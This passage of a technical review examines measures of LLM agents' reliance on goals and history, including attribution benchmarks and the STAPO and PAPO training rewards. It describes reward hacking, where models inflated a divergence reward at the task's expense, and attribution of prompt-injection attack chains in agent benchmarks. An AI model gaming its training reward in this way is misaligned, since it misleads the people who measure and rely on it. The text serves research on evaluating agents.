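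The pattern reverses when the agent carries out its task. If at least one component lay between the cause and the action, temporal gain found the cause in 46.9% of cases and leave-one-out in 12.0%. Redundancy in the history would explain this. The cause is typically the user's request, and once the agent has started to act on it, its tool calls and their results largely reveal what the request was, so deleting the request changes little. Temporal gain scores the request before those later steps appear. Nobody has tested this explanation on these trajectories, but deleting the request together with the steps that repeat it would be an easy test.

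For some unsafe actions, the benchmark also labels chains of contributing steps. An attack chain contains the steps through which a malicious influence spread, and an execution chain contains the steps the agent took to carry out the harmful action. Leave-one-out was much better at finding execution chains. Its top three components included between 64% and 90% of the labelled steps, depending on the source of the trajectories, compared with 26% to 66% for temporal gain. For attack chains, temporal gain did better in both parts of Agent3Sigma, finding 47% of the steps compared with 21% in one part and 63% compared with 29% in the other, although the second comparison rests on only 12 trajectories. In the 30 AgentDojo cases, temporal gain found none of the attack-chain steps and leave-one-out found 23%. Overall, leave-one-out tends to pick late steps and temporal gain more often picks early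 ones, as their definitions would suggest.

Liu and colleagues point out that an action may not have a single primary cause. Suppose a customer service agent cancels a reservation. It chose to cancel because the airline's policy allowed it and the customer had confirmed, but it took the reservation number from the customer's first message. Which of these counts as the cause depends on what we want to explain. Their benchmark, A3Bench, therefore pairs every action with a question. The 1,396 questions cover which policy an action was based on, where a value in it came from, how an earlier failure led to it, or what made the agent act unsafely. The correct answer is the step at which the relevant basis first took effect.

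GPT-5.6 proposed the answers, and people with experience of agent systems reviewed them. Two reviewers agreed in 97.2% of the 109 cases they both checked. Across the benchmark, however, at least one reviewer flagged 17.6% of the answers because another source was also plausible. The reviewers discussed these cases and settled on one answer for each.

The next table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the correct source for 1,041 questions about GPT-4.1's actions. This measure is 1 if the correct source always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. Each column gives the results for one of the three small models that computed the scores.

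| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B | Passes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 64 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 41 |
| Temporal gain | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 41 |
| Gradient, without the question | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.57 | not reported |
| Gradient, with the question | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 2 forward, 1 backward |

The last row shows the method that Liu and colleagues propose. It computes the gradient of the preference for the actual action over an alternative that depends on the question, then gives more weight to tokens that resemble the question's wording. It outperforms the first three rows partly because those older methods don't use the question, so they produce the same ranking whether one asks about the policy or the reservation number. The gradient without the question is a fairer comparison, and it beat leave-one-out with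 two of the three models.

Temporal gain did worst with two of the three models. With Granite, it ranked the correct source among the top three for 42% of the questions but first for only one of the 1,041 (0.1%). The opening message may have ranked first instead, if going from a nearly empty prompt to an actual conversation raised the probability of any sensible action.

### The visible basis and the cause inside the model

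Liu and colleagues use the labels in A3Bench to identify the basis of an action in the visible record, not what caused the action inside the model. For example, an agent may do what a policy requires because of its training, without any influence from the sentence in its prompt that states the policy, and the correct label would still be that sentence.

On a separate set of questions about the actions of Qwen3.5-9B, they computed scores with that model and with others. Two Granite models were much worse at reproducing the recorded actions, yet their scores agreed better with the labels than Qwen3.5-9B's own scores did. This would be hard to explain if the labels recorded what influenced Qwen3.5-9B, but not if they record what a competent reader would point to. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which only read the GPT-4.1 trajectories and named a source, was right 60.4% of the time, better than any of the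 scoring methods achieved with a single small model.

Repetition also causes errors on questions about where a value came from. In one episode, a customer asks an agent to find his new address in his order history. The ZIP code 77242 first appears in a tool result at step 12. The agent uses it at step 17 to change the address of an order, and again at step 18 to update the customer's account. The gradient method chose step 17 as the origin of the ZIP code in step 18. This counts as an error because the label is step 12. In 73.3% of its wrong answers to such questions, the method likewise chose a later mention of the value.

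The information clearly came from step 12 originally. But GPT-4.1 had both copies in its prompt when it wrote the account update, and may well have copied the nearer one. An attribution method that correctly detected this would be marked wrong.

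## What the two measures found in trained agents

Qi and colleagues applied both measures to three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct: the base model, one trained with GiGPO, and one trained with STAPO. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, in which the agent attempts each task several times. Training then reinforces episodes that ended better than the others and actions that led to better results than other actions in the same state. STAPO adds a reward for depending on the goal and history. ALFWorld contains six kinds of household chore. WebShop contains more than a million products and limits each episode to 15 steps.

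| Environment | Agent | Average KL | Average attribution score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Base | 0.40 | 0.51 | 4.1% |
| ALFWorld | GiGPO | 0.77 | 0.60 | 86.7% |
| ALFWorld | STAPO | 0.92 | 0.67 | 92.2% |
| WebShop | Base | 0.70 | 0.94 | 5.2% |
| WebShop | GiGPO | 1.22 | 1.06 | 65.0% |
| WebShop | STAPO | 1.61 | 1.12 | 69.0% |

### Reading the reliance tables

Both measures rise with success in both environments. But each environment has only three models, so a measure unrelated to success would still have a one in six chance of ranking them in order of success.

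The STAPO rows are also partly circular, because the training rewarded this same divergence on selected steps. From the base model to GiGPO, the KL divergence rose by 0.37 in ALFWorld and 0.52 in WebShop, while success rose by 82.6 and 59.8 percentage points. From GiGPO to STAPO, the divergence rose by 0.15 and 0.39, while success rose by only 5.5 and 4.0 points. Per point of success, STAPO raised the divergence about six times as much as GiGPO did in ALFWorld and eleven times as much in WebShop. This comparison is crude, because the last few points of success are usually the hardest to gain, but it is consistent with an agent that learned to increase the divergence directly. STAPO does not reward the attribution score, but the two measures rest on similar ablations, so the rise in the attribution score is not independent confirmation.

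The step from the base model to GiGPO is better evidence. GiGPO rewards success and penalises invalid actions without using the blind prompt, yet the divergence almost doubled in ALFWorld and rose by 74% in WebShop. Learning to succeed may well have made the agent depend more on its goal and its recent steps. But it also tends to make a model more certain of its actions, which can raise the divergence by itself, as the next section explains. Each model was also probably scored on its own episodes, in which case the base model's averages come almost entirely from failures, while GiGPO's in ALFWorld come mostly from successes.

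Neither measure's values can be compared directly across environments. The base agent in WebShop has a divergence of 0.70, almost as high as the GiGPO agent's in ALFWorld, but succeeds about one-seventeenth as often. Its attribution score is higher than any agent's in ALFWorld. One possible reason is that WebShop's observations reveal less of the goal and history.

The "history" in these tables is probably only the two-step window that the desklamp episode suggested. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026), which follows the GiGPO protocol, uses the same window.

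A single row may also combine one model's scores with the average success rate of other training runs. The success rates for GiGPO are identical, down to the standard deviations, to those in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, and Qi and colleagues say they took some of their baseline results from that paper. They must have computed the KL divergence and attribution scores on a model they had themselves. The possible mismatch hardly matters for GiGPO in ALFWorld, where an independent rerun in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reached 85.5%. In WebShop, the same rerun reached 67.6%, which closes more than half of the gap between GiGPO's reported success rate and STAPO's.

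In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* for their paper, Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026) answered yes to the question about error bars and pointed to the main experiments. The reliance tables, which are in an appendix, have no error bars. As of October 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of these tables and no later study that uses the two measures together. A useful study would score agents whose training raised success without rewarding the divergence. ProGPO, described in the paper with the GiGPO rerun, is such a training method, and it reached 90.1% in ALFWorld and 71.5% in WebShop with the same base model. If its divergence were as high as STAPO's, the link between success and dependence would look much less like a product of the reward.

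### Normalised entropy and outlier steps

Averages over whole episodes cannot show whether an agent neglects its goal at the particular steps where it acts badly. To find such steps, Qi and colleagues start from the entropy of the model's response, a measure of its uncertainty. But an agent may be uncertain because it is lost or simply because it has many reasonable options. They therefore compare each step with other steps in the same state, which in ALFWorld and WebShop means steps with exactly matching observations:

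$$H_n(a_t) = \frac{H(a_t) - \mu_{\tilde{s}}}{\sigma_{\tilde{s}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $H(a_t)$ is the average entropy over the tokens of the response, $\mu_{\tilde{s}}$ and $\sigma_{\tilde{s}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of this entropy among steps in state $\tilde{s}$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. $H_n$ is called the normalised entropy. In an invented example, the steps at one cabinet have a mean entropy of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so a step there with an entropy of 0.8 has a normalised entropy of 3. At a countertop where the mean is 1.2, a step with an entropy of 1.2 has a normalised entropy of 0, although the model was more uncertain at that step than at the cabinet step.

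They then take the quartiles of all the normalised entropies in a batch and flag any step more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below the lower quartile or above the upper one. If the quartiles were −0.7 and 0.7, the limits would be −2.8 and 2.8, and the step at the cabinet would be an outlier.

Two real steps show how the new measure differs from raw entropy. In the episode with the bowl, the agent has 32 available actions and goes to a countertop. The raw entropy is high enough to flag this step, but the normalised entropy is not. In the episode with the spray bottles, the agent has 16 available actions and closes an empty cabinet it has already inspected. The raw entropy is unremarkable, but high for that state, so the new measure flags the step.

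On the test sets, the outliers had lower average attribution scores and advantages than the other steps. A step's advantage compares the return from that point on with the returns of other steps in the same state, again in standard deviations. So when a model was unusually uncertain for the state it was in, the goal and history had less influence on its response, and the episode tended to go worse.

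Nearly all outliers had high entropy: 97.0% in ALFWorld and 90.9% in WebShop for the base model, and 100% for both trained agents. Qi and colleagues associate the few low-entropy outliers with repetitive loops and report that training eliminated these outliers. Some repetition remained after training, since the desklamp agent had been trained with GiGPO and still looked at cd 2 twice. Comparing attempts within the same state can miss such behaviour if most attempts share it, because confident repetition is then normal for that state.

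The normalisation also needs many visits to the same state to produce an outlier. In a group of $n$ steps, no normalised value can exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$, and two steps always get values of equal size and opposite sign, however much their entropies differ. With limits of ±2.8, a group would need at least nine steps to contain an outlier. The agent makes only eight attempts at each task, so at least one attempt would have to return to the state. The outliers would then come mainly from states that agents keep returning to, and low attribution scores might be typical of those states. The actual limits depend on the batch, and the paper does not give them.

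Qi and colleagues warn that the measure effectively becomes raw entropy for states that occur only once. But their printed formula would give zero in these cases, so the code may handle such steps separately.

### Why the outliers do not establish a cause

The researchers conclude from these results that trajectory neglect is "a primary cause of low-quality actions in long-horizon tasks". In the data, uncertainty, low attribution and poor results occur together, but earlier trouble in the episode could produce all three.

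Suppose two attempts both arrive at shelf 1 and see cd 2. One agent already holds cd 1 and has just passed a desklamp. The other has wandered for thirty steps and has two useless moves in its history. The wandering agent will probably be less certain, little in its history could raise the probability of any action, and it is more likely to run out of steps whatever it does next. The comparison treats the two situations as one state because the observations match. *UniOPSD* (2026) points out that matching observations in GiGPO's groups, which STAPO adopts, do not imply identical underlying states.

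The advantage is also a noisy measure of an action's quality. *Back to the Definition* (2026) points out that it depends on what happened to follow in a single episode, and *AdaStep* (2026) gives it less weight in states where the choice of action explains little of the variation in results. Averaging over many steps reduces the noise, so the noise does not undermine the overall pattern. Judgments about single steps remain doubtful, however, and a negative advantage alone cannot show that closing the cabinet was a mistake.

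Part of the link between entropy and attribution may come from how the two are calculated. If the model is unsure of its response even under the full prompt, the response's probability has less room to fall when the goal and history are removed. Steps selected for high entropy therefore tend to have low attribution scores, whether or not the agent has lost track of anything.

Qi and colleagues also found that the share of outliers fell from the base model to GiGPO and again to STAPO, while success rose. This is another correlation across three models, and STAPO trains directly on the outliers. In their training experiments, they tried to get better evidence by changing how much the agent depends on its goal and history and then measuring its success.

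### The divergence as a reward

On every outlier step, STAPO adds two terms to GiGPO's objective:

$$\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid (c_t)_{\setminus\mathcal{T}})\big] \;-\; \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid (c_t)_{\setminus\mathcal{T}}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid (c_t)_{\setminus\mathcal{T}})\big]$$

The term with weight $\alpha$ is the trajectory-aware reward. The term with weight $\gamma$ penalises the agent if its output under the blind prompt moves away from that of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Without this penalty, the agent could earn the reward by changing what it does when it has no goal or history, a situation that never occurs in normal use.

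In the earlier desklamp example, the blind prompt gave each of the four actions a probability of 0.25, and the divergence was 0.515 nats. If training then changed only the blind probabilities, to 0.01 for each desk and 0.49 for each of the other two actions, the divergence would rise to 3.3 nats, but the agent would behave exactly as before.

The penalty discourages this change but does not rule it out. If the reference model still gives each action a probability of 0.25, the penalty for the change is 0.6 nats, while the reward rises by 2.8. Qi and colleagues weight the two terms equally, so the change would still be a net gain. With four equally likely actions in the reference, the penalty cannot exceed ln 4, or 1.39 nats, while the reward has no upper limit. Small weights and the use of the same parameters for both outputs may prevent this in practice, and success did improve. But the paper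 does not report how far the blind outputs moved, so some of the higher divergence in the STAPO rows could come from that movement. Scoring the STAPO agent's full-prompt output against the GiGPO agent's blind output would help to test this.

The next table gives the success rates of the variants they trained. All use the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training variant | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
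| No mask, so no added reward (GiGPO) | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| Reward computed by removing the goal only | 89.0% | 66.6% |
| Reward computed by removing the history only | 90.9% | 68.2% |
| Reward computed by removing both (STAPO) | 92.2% | 69.0% |
| STAPO without the blind-prompt penalty | 88.3% | 65.9% |
| The same, with a stronger ordinary penalty | 84.6% | 67.0% |
| STAPO with outliers located by raw entropy | 89.6% | 67.2% |

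All three masks improved on GiGPO. But in WebShop the largest improvement was 4.0 points, and the standard deviations across training runs were 3.2 points for GiGPO and 2.5 for STAPO. The table of variants has no error bars, so the order of the masks in WebShop is uncertain.

Most of the improvement required the blind-prompt penalty. Without it, the reward and the ordinary penalty for drifting from the reference model on full prompts brought only 1.6 of the 5.5 points in ALFWorld and 0.9 of the 4.0 in WebShop. Perhaps the blind-prompt penalty makes the model earn its reward by using the goal and history, as intended. It might also stabilise training in some way unrelated to either. The paper does not include a run with this penalty and no reward, which would help decide between these explanations. It also does not include a run that applies both terms to the same number of randomly chosen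 steps, which would test whether locating the outliers matters.

Larger weights on the added reward terms did not always improve performance. In WebShop, Qi and colleagues set both weights to the same value and varied it. The success rate was 73.9% at 0.005, compared with 69.0% at their standard setting of 0.01. At 0.04, the average score, which gives partial credit for purchases, fell to 82.7, slightly below GiGPO's 83.1. They attribute this to the added terms outweighing the task reward. They did not publish the divergence at each weight. If the divergence kept rising while the score fell, that would be direct evidence that an agent can increase this measure of dependence without performing better.

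The result that best supports their account comes from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop. This model began so poorly that with GiGPO its success rate stayed at zero throughout training. With STAPO it did learn, although it also had no successes to learn from in roughly the first 50 updates. Both methods penalised invalid actions, so that penalty alone was not enough. STAPO's added terms evidently helped the agent reach its first successes, perhaps by making it follow its shopping instructions, or by making its behaviour more varied until some purchases happened to be right.

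STAPO also outperformed GiGPO with larger models: 96.9% against 90.8% in ALFWorld at 7 billion parameters, and 97.2% against 93.2% at 14 billion. In Sokoban, with images, it reached 80.5% against 76.9%. In the search task, the average gain was only about one point. Qi and colleagues explain this by the short episodes, which have at most four turns and leave little time for neglect. Groups of matching states also averaged only about 2.2 steps in this task, which is very few for calculating normalised entropy. Qi and colleagues report the divergence and attribution scores only for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so it is unknown whether the larger agents also came to depend more on their goals.

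### PAPO and the collapse of a similar reward

A year earlier, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried much the same reward on models that answer questions about images, in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*. They had examined 200 wrong answers from a trained model and found that 67% came from misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, rewards divergence between the model's output with the original image and its output with a copy in which typically 60% of the patches are hidden. Average accuracy on their tests rose by 4.4% to 17.5% relative to ordinary training, and perception errors fell by 30.5%. Qi and colleagues did not make an equivalent check on STAPO by counting how often their agents lost track of the goal before and after training.

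The reward also failed in some settings. A 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 47.9% without the reward, rose to 49.9% at a weight of 0.02, and dropped to 34.4% at 0.04. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed even at 0.02 unless the training included a further safeguard. The collapsed model wrote words unrelated to the question in the middle of its reasoning. Wang and colleagues call this hacking, where the model over-optimises the divergence at the expense of the task.

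As the collapse set in, the divergence fell sharply along with the task reward, while entropy rose whether the model saw the original or the masked image. Watching only for suspiciously high divergence would therefore not have been enough to detect the failure. Penalizing entropy with both images worked best, while penalizing it with the masked image alone only delayed the collapse. This result is relevant to STAPO, whose special penalty also acts only on the ablated prompts, though it uses a different quantity and keeps the ordinary penalty on full prompts.

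The way PAPO computes the divergence may have contributed. The formula Wang and colleagues print resembles the k3 estimator but inverts its ratio. For a token with probability 0.7 given the original image and 0.01 given the masked one, k3 gives 3.3, while the printed formula gives 64.8. Training on the printed version would strongly reward a model for making its own tokens extremely unlikely when the image is masked. Their code may differ from the formula.

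Hiding the entire image led to a faster collapse and smaller gains than hiding 60% to 80% of it. Wang and colleagues explain that full masking encourages the model to attend to the image regardless of its content. Full masking therefore encourages sensitivity rather than informational dependence, and the trajectory-blind prompt is the equivalent of a fully masked image. STAPO's results do not suggest that removing less would help, since removing both parts worked better than removing either alone. But nobody has tried a reward that leaves a history in place and changes its content.

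### Later rewards of the same kind

Later work on images has changed both the comparison and what the training rewards. In *Staying VIGILant* (2026), the blind condition keeps the image but blocks the text from attending to it. This scored 86.9 on a test for objects that a model wrongly claims to see, compared with 84.7 when the blind condition used a black image. *PRPO* (2026) argues that a large divergence can come from sound use of the image or from brittle over-sensitivity to it. The method therefore adds a second divergence, between the original image and a slightly altered one, and favours tokens for which this second divergence is small. The equivalent for an agent would be to reword its history without changing the facts, which should make little difference to its actions.

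*Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured the image divergence token by token and found it concentrated in few tokens. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) used a similar measure and found that 3.2% of about a million reasoning tokens accounted for 74.1% of the total. If agents are similar, an average of 0.92 in ALFWorld could come from a handful of words per response, and rewarding the average could reinforce whichever words are easiest to change.

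A different solution is to reward only the kind of dependence that helps. *InfoMem* (2026) trains agents that read long documents in pieces and keep notes, and rewards notes for making the correct answer more probable:

$$r_{\mathrm{gain}} = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\ln P_\theta(y^* \mid x, M) - \frac{1}{|y^*|}\ln P_\theta(y^* \mid x, \varnothing)$$

where $x$ is the question, $M$ the notes, $y^*$ the correct answer and $|y^*|$ its length in tokens. Notes that change the output without favouring the right answer earn nothing. The term without notes is the same for all attempts at a question, so it cancels when the training compares those attempts with one another, and the model gains nothing by doing worse without its notes. *HiMPO* (2026) scores each update to an agent's memory in a similar way, by how much more probable the target answer becomes than with the previous memory.

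These rewards need a known answer, but most steps in ALFWorld have no single correct action. A divergence can be computed without a known answer, which makes it convenient for training. However, the divergence reward is the same whether the history led the agent to the lamp or back to the bed.

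## What a high or low score does and does not show

The STAPO agent's average divergence of 0.92 nats in ALFWorld shows that the model's output changes when the goal and history are removed from its prompt. It does not show that the agent acts on the information in its history, because output can be sensitive to the removal of text without depending on the information in that text. Nor does it show that the agent learned to use its history better than an agent with a score of 0.77, because the divergence also responds strongly to the model's confidence. Low scores can mislead as well, because information can be present in the prompt, or even in the model's internal state, without affecting the score.

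### Two parts of the divergence

Consider all the histories with which an agent might arrive at the same observation $s$. Keep the goal and everything that survives the ablation fixed, and let only the history vary. Let $\pi_h$ be the distribution over actions under the full prompt with history $h$, $\bar{\pi}$ the average of these distributions over histories, and $q$ the distribution under the ablated prompt. Because the ablated prompt does not contain $h$, $q$ is the same for every history. For any action $a$,

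$$\ln \frac{\pi_h(a)}{q(a)} = \ln \frac{\pi_h(a)}{\bar{\pi}(a)} + \ln \frac{\bar{\pi}(a)}{q(a)}$$

Now average over actions, weighted by $\pi_h$, and then over histories. The left side becomes the average KL divergence between the full and ablated prompts. The term with $\pi_h$ and $\bar{\pi}$ becomes the mutual information between history and action, in the form that Fox and Tishby use. The last ratio does not depend on $h$, so averaging over histories simply turns its weights into $\bar{\pi}$. The result is

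$$\mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_h \,\|\, q)\big] = I(H; A \mid s) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar{\pi} \,\|\, q)$$

Only the mutual information measures informational dependence. The remaining term, which we call the mismatch, measures how far the agent's average behaviour at this observation is from its behaviour when the history is missing.

Three hypothetical agents show how much the mismatch can matter. Each has two possible actions and two equally common histories, and assigns each action a probability of 0.5 under the ablated prompt.

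| Agent | After history 1 | After history 2 | Average KL | Mutual information | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores what the history says | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 |
| Follows the history | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0 |
| Follows it some of the time | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.184 | 0.102 | 0.082 |

The agent that ignores its history has a divergence of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats, the same as the agent that follows its history and twice that of the agent that follows it some of the time. Leave-one-out attribution has the same weakness. If the agent that ignores its history takes its usual action, the history gets a score of ln(0.9/0.5) = +0.59, although any other history would have led to the same probabilities.

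The mismatch would be zero if the model responded to a missing history by averaging over the histories it might have been given. A model has little reason to learn this if its training prompts always include a history. If the ablation also removes the goal, while every history in the average belongs to the same task, the mismatch includes the goal's influence. In that case, not all of the mismatch is error, and the share that is error cannot be determined from the divergence alone.

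This also affects STAPO's blind-prompt penalty, which keeps $q$ fixed but lets $\bar{\pi}$ change. An agent could start by giving two actions a probability of 0.5 each under every prompt, then learn to give them 0.9 and 0.1 whenever its prompt contains a history. Its reward would rise by 0.368 nats and the penalty would stay at zero. The task reward would discourage this if the favoured action were often wrong, but not if it were usually a reasonable choice.

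### Goal dependence in InfoBot

Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, used the mutual information version for goals. Their agents were small neural networks that explored mazes and connected rooms, with a new goal in each episode. For an agent in state $S$ with goal $G$, they wrote

$$I(A; G \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(A \mid S, G) \,\|\, \pi_0(A \mid S)\big)\big], \qquad \pi_0(A \mid S) = \sum_g p(g)\, \pi(A \mid S, g)$$

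They call $\pi_0$ the default policy. It averages the agent's behaviour over all the goals it might have had, so there is no mismatch.

Unlike STAPO, they penalised dependence on the goal, so that the agent would learn habits that work for many goals and depart from them only when this helped. After training on small layouts, the agent found its target in 81% of episodes in a larger one, compared with 56% for an ordinary agent and 44% for the same network without the penalty. An agent that depends less on its goal can therefore perform better, at least in new environments. This result comes from simple mazes and may not hold for language models, but it is a reason not to assume that a higher score is better.

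Averaging over every goal is often impractical, so Goyal and colleagues replaced the average with a substitute distribution over the network's internal encoding of the goal. In their experiments the substitute was a fixed bell-shaped distribution, though they note that a network could also learn it. The divergence from a substitute is an upper bound on the mutual information, for the same reason as in the identity above. This does little harm when the aim is to reduce dependence, because lowering the bound also limits the mutual information. Raising the bound, as STAPO's reward does, does not guarantee that the mutual information increases.

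They also used the divergence as a reward in a safer way, by freezing the trained network and giving a new agent a bonus for visiting states where the frozen network's divergence was high. The new agent could increase its reward by visiting those states, but not by changing the divergence. In a five-room maze it succeeded in 85% of episodes, compared with 54% for the best of the other exploration methods. In the easier three-room maze, two of those methods did slightly better.

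### Averaging over histories with the same observation

We can measure dependence on the history by replacing the ablated prompt with a similar average. The procedure below is a proposal, not an established method, and no published study seems to apply it to agents' histories.

1. Run the agent many times on the same task, and collect the steps at which it received the same observation and the same list of available actions.
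2. Put the history of each step into a prompt that is otherwise identical, including the step number.
3. Compute the model's distribution over the available actions under each of these prompts.
4. Average the distributions, compute the KL divergence of each one from the average, and take the mean.

The result estimates the mutual information between history and action at that observation. The mismatch is the divergence from the trajectory-blind prompt, computed for the same steps, minus this estimate.

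STAPO's groups of steps with matching observations already provide much of what is needed to test swapped histories. The steps in a group may come from different underlying situations. That is a drawback for judging actions, but it is useful here because the history can only matter if the same observation can follow different events. The swapped-in histories are also more natural than those in a typical swapped-history prompt, because each one led to this observation.

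Qi and colleagues draw each group from repeated attempts at a single task. All the steps in a group therefore share a goal, so averaging over them can test only dependence on the history. Testing dependence on the goal would require keeping the history and observation fixed and averaging over other goals that make sense in the same room, as the default policy in *InfoBot* does.

Small groups also distort the estimate. With $n$ histories, the mean divergence from their average cannot exceed $\ln n$, which is 0.69 nats for two histories and 2.08 for eight. The estimate tends to be too low because each history is part of the average we compare it with. Leaving each history out of its own comparison makes the estimate too high on average. Reporting both versions gives a rough range for the true value if the histories come from independent attempts, rather than from several visits to one cabinet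 in a single episode.

The score also depends on the choice of histories. A well-trained agent may always reach the desk by the same route, so its histories hardly differ and its score is close to zero, even if a different history would change its actions. A fair comparison of two agents uses the same pool of histories for both.

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues faced the same issue in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), which measures how text placed before a question affects a model's answer. They defined a context's "persuasion score" as the KL divergence of the model's answer distribution given that context from its average answer distribution over all contexts. A question's "susceptibility" is the average persuasion score across contexts. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) restates susceptibility as the conditional mutual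 information between context and answer.

For each of 122 topics, Du and colleagues wrote 600 contexts, such as a claim about a country's capital. Contexts that mentioned the subject of the question scored significantly higher for persuasiveness than others in 95% to 100% of the topics with open questions, depending on the model. But contexts that made one model adopt their answer scored significantly higher than the rest in only 59% of topics with open questions and 34% with yes-or-no questions. So even with a suitable baseline, a large change in probabilities and a changed answer do not always occur together. Du and colleagues also warn that the scores depend on which contexts one samples.

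If the agent reasons before it acts, there are too many possible responses to list. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, have a method for this case. They take the reasoning that a model wrote for one prompt and use teacher forcing to score it under every prompt in the batch. The estimate of mutual information is the average of

$$\ln p(z_i \mid x_i) - \ln \frac{1}{P} \sum_{j=1}^{P} p(z_i \mid x_j)$$

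where $z_i$ is the reasoning written for prompt $x_i$ and $P$ is the number of prompts. They usually divide this by the length of the reasoning. A simpler version counts how often a piece of reasoning is most probable under the prompt it came from. With 64 prompts, chance would give 1.56%.

The prompts being compared differ in every respect, including the current observation, so a high value does not show that the agent uses its history. The method could test this if it compared only histories that reach the same observation.

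Their results also suggest that an agent like the first one in the table could realistically occur. During reinforcement learning, mutual information fell before success did, while the reasoning remained varied within each prompt. The models had begun to write text that looked diverse but was much the same for every input, which Wang and colleagues call template collapse. Across their training runs, mutual information had a rank correlation with success of up to +0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. A correlation of 0.39 is modest, so mutual information is better for detecting template collapse than for predicting how well an agent will perform.

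### Sharper probabilities raise the divergence

A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to one. Multiplying all the logits by the same number greater than one shifts probability toward the highest-scoring options without changing the ranking, and this can change the divergence a great deal.

| Full prompt | Ablated prompt | KL (nats) | Total variation | Top action changes | Entropy under full prompt |
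|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600, 0.400 | 0.400, 0.600 | 0.081 | 0.20 | yes | 0.673 |
| The same with logits tripled: 0.771, 0.229 | 0.229, 0.771 | 0.660 | 0.54 | yes | 0.538 |
| 0.900, 0.100 | 0.800, 0.200 | 0.037 | 0.10 | no | 0.325 |
| The same with logits tripled: 0.999, 0.001 | 0.985, 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.01 | no | 0.010 |

In the first pair of rows, the divergence rises eightfold although the model's preferred action under each prompt does not change. Even a slight sharpening, to probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36 that are reversed under the ablated prompt, doubles the original divergence to 0.161 nats. Scoring the original model at a temperature of 0.4 instead of 1.0, which multiplies its logits by 2.5, would give 0.474. In the second pair of rows, both prompts favour the same action and the divergence falls. Sharpening therefore tends to increase the divergence at steps where the goal or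 history changes the preferred action and can reduce it elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues describe falling entropy as a natural outcome of reinforcement learning, as the model becomes more specialised and confident. Some of the rise from 0.40 to 0.77 nats between the base model and GiGPO in ALFWorld could therefore come from greater confidence alone. The tables with these figures do not include entropy, so we cannot tell how much.

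The larger divergence does reflect a difference in behavior if the agent samples its actions, because a sharper model then acts differently more often when the history changes. Mutual information rises for the same reason. Suppose one history gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and an equally common history gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Tripling the logits raises the mutual information between history and action from 0.020 to 0.156 nats. This increase does not show that training taught the model anything new about how its history bears on the task.

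One way to separate confidence from a change in preferences is to score both models on the same recorded steps, with the trained model's logits multiplied by a constant chosen so that its average entropy under the full prompt equals the base model's. If the trained model still has the higher divergence, a uniform gain in confidence cannot explain the difference. But training may sharpen some decisions more than others, and a single constant cannot correct for that.

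It also helps to report three other figures with the divergence, all of which come from the same forward passes:

- total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability
- the share of steps at which the most probable action changes
- the entropy under each prompt

The share of changed top actions is the most useful of these for an agent that always takes its most probable action, because sharpening does not affect it. It can also show that a real effect on the probabilities has no practical consequence. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file-tidying experiment, two versions of a prompt differed only in whether a file was locked. When the agent had the same written reasoning in both, the lock still changed the log-probability of moving the file, but the agent's choice of whether to move it changed in at most two of 114 pairs for one model and two of 104 for the other.

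### Converting nats into changed behaviour

Total variation is easier to interpret than nats. It is the largest amount by which the ablation changes the probability of any set of actions, so a value of 0.2 means that no event defined by the agent's action becomes more than 20 percentage points more or less likely. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, connects it to the KL divergence in nats:

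$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}$$

In the earlier example with fresh reasoning, the agent goes to a desk 88.5% of the time with the full prompt and 36.5% with the blind prompt. The total variation is 0.52, just under the upper bound of 0.54 that follows from the divergence of 0.59 nats.

The upper bound that KL divergence places on total variation can be far above the actual value. Suppose an action has probability 0.05 under the full prompt and one in a million under the ablated one, and a single alternative has the remaining probability in each case. The divergence is 0.49 nats, which gives a bound of 0.50, but the actual total variation is 0.05. Most of the divergence comes from one rare action becoming much rarer. At 2 nats or more, the bound is at least 1, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1.

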